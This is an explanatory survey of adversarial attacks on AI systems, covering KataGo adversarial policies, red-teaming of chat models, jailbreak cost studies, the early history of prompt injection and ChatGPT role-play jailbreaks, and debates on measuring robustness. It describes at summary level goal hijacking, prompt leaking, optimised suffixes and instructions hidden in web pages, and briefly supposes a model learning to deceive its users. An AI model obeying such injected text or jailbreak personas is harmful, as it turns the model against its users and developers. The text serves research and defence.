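Research on language models gave a different reason for optimism. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared older text models with pretrained transformers such as BERT, which learn from a large body of general text before developers adapt them to a task. They trained each model on one kind of text, such as reviews by professional film critics, and tested it on another, such as reviews by the public.

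The pretrained models did much better. When rating how similar two sentences are, an older network scored more than 35% lower on unfamiliar text, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more data, scored slightly higher. After BERT was trained on transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was right 81.4% of the time on calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

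The researchers also tested whether models became less confident on text unrelated to their task. Older models were often more confident on such text than on ordinary inputs, much like the image networks that classified random noise as digits. Pretrained models always did better than chance but were far from reliable.

Larger versions of BERT and of a related model lost as much accuracy on unfamiliar text as smaller ones did, although larger image networks had been more robust to unfamiliar pictures. More varied training data seemed to help, but the quantity of data could not fully explain BERT's greater robustness, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while one of the less robust older methods used word embeddings trained on 840 billion.

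Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out attacks because they thought, citing Gilmer and colleagues, that adversarial examples often had little to do with real-world performance. Their results therefore cover only accidental changes. Months earlier, TextFooler had made BERT misjudge most film reviews by swapping synonyms. A model can handle a new kind of review well and still fail on one that somebody has rewritten to mislead it. Even the advantage on accidental changes had limits, since Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models and found that the pretrained ones were less robust than older ones when part of the data was noisy.

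### Beating a superhuman Go program

The models in these experiments still made many ordinary mistakes, so more capable models might have been harder to attack. Programs that play the board game Go allowed a harder test of this idea. The best ones played far better than any human, and they had learned by playing millions of games against themselves, which should expose weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its parameters, and it could only make legal moves in the games.

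The paper's first version, from November 2022, described one attack, in which the adversary led KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves from its network alone, without searching ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. But KataGo without search is only about as good as a top-100 European player, and a simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

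The researchers then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule in place, and published the result in a later version. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running with enough search to be much stronger than the best humans. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

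KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer.

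The table shows how often the strongest adversaries won. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47 |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5 |
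| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78 |

More search made the Go programs harder to beat, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits. Searching that much took more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Wang and colleagues judged search a valid way to improve robustness, though not enough on its own. They likened it to methods that let a language model consider alternatives or criticise its own answer before replying.

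The defences also increased the computation needed for an attack. Further training of the first ring adversary took 1,155 GPU-days, on top of the original 2,223, and produced fewer wins. After the nine rounds of training, a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program could still beat KataGo at 512 visits, but it made little progress at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, but the defence did not generalise to new rings. To a human player, these differed only slightly from the old ones and were no harder to handle.

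These results are the clearest evidence that a system can perform very well on average and still have a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Programs that learn by playing themselves may never meet a strategy they wouldn't choose, and language models learn differently. But an attack in Go resembles a jailbreak more than an altered photograph does, because the attacker can play any legal move and isn't confined to a norm ball.

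### Larger chat models under attack

One study from before ChatGPT tested size directly on conversational models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, asked 324 paid workers to make an AI assistant say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. The assistant ran on models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and on one of four types at each size:

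- a plain language model that had seen one example of a conversation
- a model that had seen 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model that wrote 16 answers, from which a second model chose the two least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learned to give answers that a second model rated as helpful and harmless

The workers did not know which model they were talking to. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the second model separately scored how harmful the answers were.

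The models trained with human feedback became significantly harder to attack as they grew, but size made no clear difference for the other three types. The models that chose among 16 answers were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Against people who could adapt their attacks, the 14 examples gave no significant protection over the plain model, although the company's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that the examples worked well.

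The result suggests that training against harmful answers works better on larger models, and that size does little without it. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because Ganguli and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeded with a small, fixed amount of effort. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, about 50 people produced some 80% of the attempts, and workers on the main platform earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. A model could do better on their measure and still fail against someone who spent a week attacking it.

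### What an attack costs

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) later measured attackers' effort directly in *Risk Under Pressure*, by counting the arithmetic operations an attacker needs before half of all attempts to jailbreak a model succeed. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, with three kinds of attack. One uses gradients to search for text to add to a request, one has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and one applies ready-made templates. The table gives the number of operations, in trillions, and the share of requests for which the attack succeeded within ten tries.

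| Attack | Cost, 0.5 billion parameters | Cost, 3 billion | Cost, 7 billion | Success, 0.5 billion (%) | Success, 3 billion (%) | Success, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99 | 81 | 73 |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99 | 98 | 94 |

The gradient search needed 20 times as many resources on the largest model as on the smallest, and the templates needed 2.8 times as many. Larger models were harder to attack in that sense, but the templates succeeded almost as often on the largest model as on the smallest.

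Even the twentyfold increase overstates the larger model's resistance. That model is about 15 times the size of the smallest and takes about 15 times as many operations to run, which accounts for most of the increase. The fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resisted the gradient search.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that their findings agree with earlier work, including a 2025 study by Howe and colleagues. In that work, larger models were not consistently more robust, while attackers who used more computation gained a significant and predictable advantage.

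Training affected robustness at least as much as size did, and sometimes made models easier to attack. The researchers followed Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, through successive stages of training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, in which the model imitates good answers. That rose to 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rewriting succeeded less often against a safety-trained version of another model, Qwen3-4B, than against the original (75% of requests, down from 98%), but the gradient search succeeded more often (67%, up from 36%). The researchers suggested that the safety training had used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like the strings that a gradient search produces.

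All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the attackers had only ten tries and did not adapt their methods to each model's defences. The costs also include running the model, but someone who attacks a company's chat model online leaves most of that expense to the company, and can do the expensive search on a small model instead. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, text they had optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to a model with 8 billion parameters.

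## Which kind of attacker did language models meet?

Image researchers usually imagined an attacker who knew a model's parameters, computed gradients and made small changes to a given image. The people who attacked language models in 2022 mostly typed ordinary sentences into a text box, read the reply and tried again.

### Practice against hostile users

Researchers who built chatbots had expected attackers like these because they had already met some. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had goaded it into offensive language until its developers shut it down. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues cited that case in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), where they set out to make a detector of offensive messages harder to fool.

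They started with a classifier based on BERT and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier on them and asked workers to beat both the original and the new version. They collected three rounds of messages this way.

The workers rarely swore when trying to fool the classifier. Profanity appeared in 2.6% of messages in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, compared with 18.2% of the offensive messages that other workers wrote with no classifier to fool. The messages that fooled the classifier relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

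Dinan and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which penalises both missed offences and false alarms. On the adversarial messages, the final classifier scored 67.6%, against 41.8% for one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. But after each of the first two retrainings, workers wrote another 1,000 messages that the new classifier missed. The final classifier also scored lower than the original on Wikipedia comments, at 78.0% against 83.3%.

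In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had people attack the chatbot instead of the detector. They asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with several bots while trying to provoke unsafe replies, and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. In 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages each, about 40% of all messages were offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Since the bots wrote about half of all messages, roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive. The workers usually provoked the bots by being offensive themselves or asking inappropriate questions.

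Xu and colleagues used these conversations to train a classifier that checked both the user's messages and the bot's replies. When it flagged a message, the bot gave a stock apology or changed the subject. They also tried to make the classifier unnecessary by adding safe replies to the bot's training data wherever the conversation called for them, which resembles how later chat models learned to refuse. They reported that both methods made bots safer than existing alternatives did. A version of the work appeared the next year as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021).

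These researchers described the attacker of 2022 quite accurately, as a person with no technical knowledge who can write anything and keep the conversation going. Their idea of the harm was narrower, mostly offensive language. Their bots imitated human conversation instead of carrying out instructions, so an attacker had no instructions to override.

### Text that the model takes for an order

GPT-3 did follow instructions, and developers built software that relied on this. A developer could write an instruction to translate some text, add whatever the user typed, and send the combined text to GPT-3. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which the text to be translated contained its own instruction, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating the text. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt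 injection" for this attack.

Willison, a programmer who had been experimenting with GPT-3, compared the attack with SQL injection, an old weakness of websites. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's name directly into a database command, so a visitor who enters code as a name can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name only as data. Willison wanted the same separation for GPT-3. One version already accepted instructions and input separately, but it still followed instructions in the input. By April 2023 he thought real separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

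On 15 September, a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Twitter users quickly made it reveal the company's instructions and write a threat against the president. Other people had suggested defences, such as enclosing the user's text in quotation marks or asking a second model to look for attacks, but users soon posted ways around both. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to stop SQL injection and many other attacks but had no idea how to stop this one reliably.

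In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the security company Preamble says it had found the weakness earlier and privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Preamble called its attacks "handcrafted adversarial examples", so it saw the connection with the older research. Willison learned of Wallace and colleagues' trigger sequences from someone else and listed them as further reading.

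Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, made the first systematic measurements in November. They tried two kinds of attack on 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the application print a chosen sentence, and in prompt leaking, reveal the developer's instructions. Their best hand-written attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time at goal hijacking and 23.6% at prompt leaking. They concluded that even "low-aptitude, but sufficiently ill-intentioned agents" could exploit GPT-3.

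More capable versions of GPT-3 were generally easier to hijack. The attack succeeded 13.8% of the time on the least capable version, 30.5% on an older version of the most capable one, and 58.6% on the newer version. People who expected robustness to come with capability had hoped for the opposite. The result makes sense if the attack depends on the model's skill at following instructions, since a model that is better at following the developer's instructions may also be better at following the attacker's.

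### The first day of ChatGPT

Prompt injection mostly affected developers and the users of their software. With ChatGPT, anybody could attack the model directly. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post that collected examples, reports that users broke through the safeguards almost immediately and had found several methods by the end of the day. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes the best-known method, in which users asked the chatbot to play a character that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. It then produced slurs and conspiracy theories.

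None of this took gradients, but a crowd can try many inputs. Suppose that one wording in 100,000 gets past a model's refusals. One person trying 20 wordings has about a 0.02% chance of finding one that works. If 50,000 people each try 20 different wordings, they can expect to find about ten and post them for others to copy. Goodfellow had argued in 2018 that security depends on whether attackers can find mistakes easily and repeat them reliably. A public chat service with a large audience on Twitter made both easier.

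### Three attacks in the 2018 scheme

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five categories by how freely they can choose the input. The categories were meant for classifiers, but they can be tried on attacks against language models. The table describes a role-play jailbreak, a suffix of the kind that Zou and colleagues' search produces, and an instruction hidden in a web page that an AI assistant reads for its user.

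| | Role-play jailbreak | Optimised suffix | Instruction in a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer the model has learned to refuse | An answer the model has learned to refuse | An action the user did not ask for, such as sending out private data |
| Access | Can send messages and read replies | Knows the parameters of at least one model, often a different one from the target | Can put text where the assistant will read it, usually without seeing the result |
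| Starting point | None, since the attacker writes the whole message | A harmful request of the attacker's choice | Any page the attacker can edit |
| Constraint on the input | None | None on its meaning or appearance | Must look ordinary if a person will see it |
| Closest category | Unconstrained input | Unconstrained input | Non-suspicious input |

A role-play jailbreak fits poorly under "content-constrained input", even though the message has to convey what the attacker wants to know. In the original example of that category, a spammer needs the advertisement itself to reach the recipient. Someone who writes a jailbreak wants the model's output and can use any input that produces it.

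The optimised suffix is more like the altered panda, since the attacker adds something to an input that the model handles correctly. But the attacker chooses the request and can add as much text as the model accepts, so having to start from such an input is hardly a restriction. The added text is usually gibberish, which a developer could try to filter out. The attacker would then need text that passes the filter, whereas the "non-suspicious" category is about inputs that look normal to a person.

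The web page is an example of what *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) calls indirect injection, in which the instruction comes from an outside source instead of the user. It closely matches Gilmer and colleagues' example of the voice assistant that unlocks a security system. In both cases the attacker uses a machine against the person it serves. If only the assistant will read the hidden text, the attacker doesn't need to disguise it, and the input is unconstrained.

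That example works only if the device does not announce what it has done. An AI assistant meets that condition when it carries out a long task while its user does something else. Gilmer and colleagues also discussed having the device notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which requires no change to the model. An assistant that asks its user before sending an email applies the same idea.

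### When the attacker wins without a wrong label

The five categories fit these attacks reasonably well, but the scheme's definition of success does not. Gilmer and colleagues assumed that an attacker succeeds by making the model mislabel something. A jailbreak fits that definition if the model's decision to answer or refuse counts as a label.

This works only for part of the problem. A model may wrongly agree to help but give useless instructions, so the attacker gains nothing. An attacker may also succeed even when every label is right, by splitting a forbidden question into several innocent ones that the model should answer and then combining the answers.

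Prompt injection poses a different difficulty, because the correct response depends on who wrote the text. If a user tells an assistant to forward an email, the assistant should do so. If the same instruction appears in a web page that the user asked it to summarise, it should only summarise the page. Labelling the instruction as harmful or harmless does not separate the two cases, since the wording is identical in both.

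Gilmer and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They wrote that if an attacker had an easier way to succeed without causing a labelling error, their kind of game might be missing something important about the system's security. They also mentioned an older scheme that scores how bad each outcome is for the attacker and for the defender, and said they had used right and wrong labels for simplicity. The older scheme suits chat models better because it would score a rude remark differently from working instructions for a weapon, though somebody would still have to decide the scores.

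### What the sceptics foresaw

The sceptics were right about the attackers' methods. The first people to attack GPT-3 applications and ChatGPT guessed at what would work, much like the users who had fooled the Not Hotdog app.

Their advice about what to study was less useful as a warning about attacks on language models. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that researchers should consider hypothetical threats as well as real ones, but wanted them to favour situations that already existed. In 2018 that meant studying spam, malware, copyright filters and face recognition. No company yet offered the public a chat model that followed instructions and refused some of them, so nobody could have observed an attack on one.

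The advice worked better for people who already had chatbots. Dinan and colleagues started from the real attack on Tay and prepared for hostile users three years before ChatGPT. The advice could not have led them to prompt injection, which became possible only when developers began building software from written instructions. Goodside posted his examples four days before the recruitment company launched its bot in September 2022.

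In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that attackers who may never appear are still worth studying, because an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case. He agrees that nobody will gain anything by making a classifier label a cat as guacamole. But if someone trying to cause a failure cannot do it, he reasons, the failure will not happen by chance either. This applies even where there is no attacker, for example if a developer worries that a model might happen to learn to deceive its users.

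His argument requires the adversary to be strong. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst case for an input x roughly as

$$W(x)=\max_{x'\in C(x)} d\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)$$

where C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use instead of x, f is the model, and d measures how much its output changes. An attack that causes a change of a certain size shows that W is at least that large. A certificate shows that W is no larger than some limit. On small image problems, researchers could often calculate both and knew that the true value lay between them.

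For a chat model, C(x) may contain every possible text, people disagree about how to measure d, and nobody has a useful certificate for a large model. Researchers therefore depend on attacks. When an attack fails, they often cannot tell whether the model is robust or the attack was too weak.

Optimisation gave good estimates of robustness on images because it found worst-case inputs far better than people could. People have often been better than optimisation at finding such inputs for language models. A researcher in 2018 who prepared for optimised attacks would therefore have been right that worst-case inputs existed, but would have underestimated how well ordinary users could find them.

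### An old field with a harder problem

Some of the researchers who had spent years breaking image defences later compared that work with attacks on language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that the problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They first circulated the paper in 2025 under another title.

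The norm ball has no obvious replacement for language models. It limited changes to an image so that the correct answer stayed the same. A chat model, however, should never give out certain information, whatever the input, so any text that obtains it counts as an attack. Without a limit on the input, defences are difficult to compare. It is also unclear what counts as a successful attack. If a user supplies a harmful passage and the model repeats it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing new.

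Developers of image defences could at least train against an approximation of the worst attack. Rando and colleagues say defences for language models mostly rely on known attacks, separate filters, random changes to the input, or training that disturbs the model's internal numbers. None of these has a well-defined measure of how secure it is.

Evaluation has become harder too. Researchers usually use another language model to judge a chat model's answers, and this judge may count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. A defence with a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the attacks that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

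Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than defending an image classifier, because the classifier must still recognise guacamole, whereas a chat model never has to explain how to make explosives. They reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge and that attackers can ask for it in pieces. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful text under attack.

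Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. They point out that researchers have lost a useful way to check their tests. An attacker allowed to change a picture without limit can always fool a classifier, if only by replacing the picture with another one, so when such an attack failed, researchers knew that the test was faulty. Automated attacks on chat models often fail even with no limit on the input, so a failed attack no longer shows that the test is faulty.

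They therefore ask for simpler problems with measurable answers. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives one hidden input. Researchers would know in advance that a successful attack exists, and could tell immediately whether a search had found one, without judging whether an answer was harmful. A narrower test of harm could check only whether a model writes slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general.

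Schwinn and colleagues also doubted that independent researchers would break language-model defences as often as they had broken image defences, because the work takes so much time and computing power. But in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the defences they tested.

The request for simpler problems revives the 2018 argument, since a hidden key is as much a toy problem as the norm ball was. Rando and colleagues answer that a paper should state whether it aims to secure a real system or to advance scientific understanding, and that readers should judge it by that aim. They see little hope of solving the broader problem if researchers cannot solve small, well-defined ones.

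Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests could give false confidence. They mention that politely rewording a harmful request was enough to get past most leading models of the time, a weakness that people found and automated attacks had missed. They also see an advantage in defending chat models, because a filter can check whether an answer is harmful. Defenders of image classifiers never had this advantage, since a label such as "guacamole" doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong.
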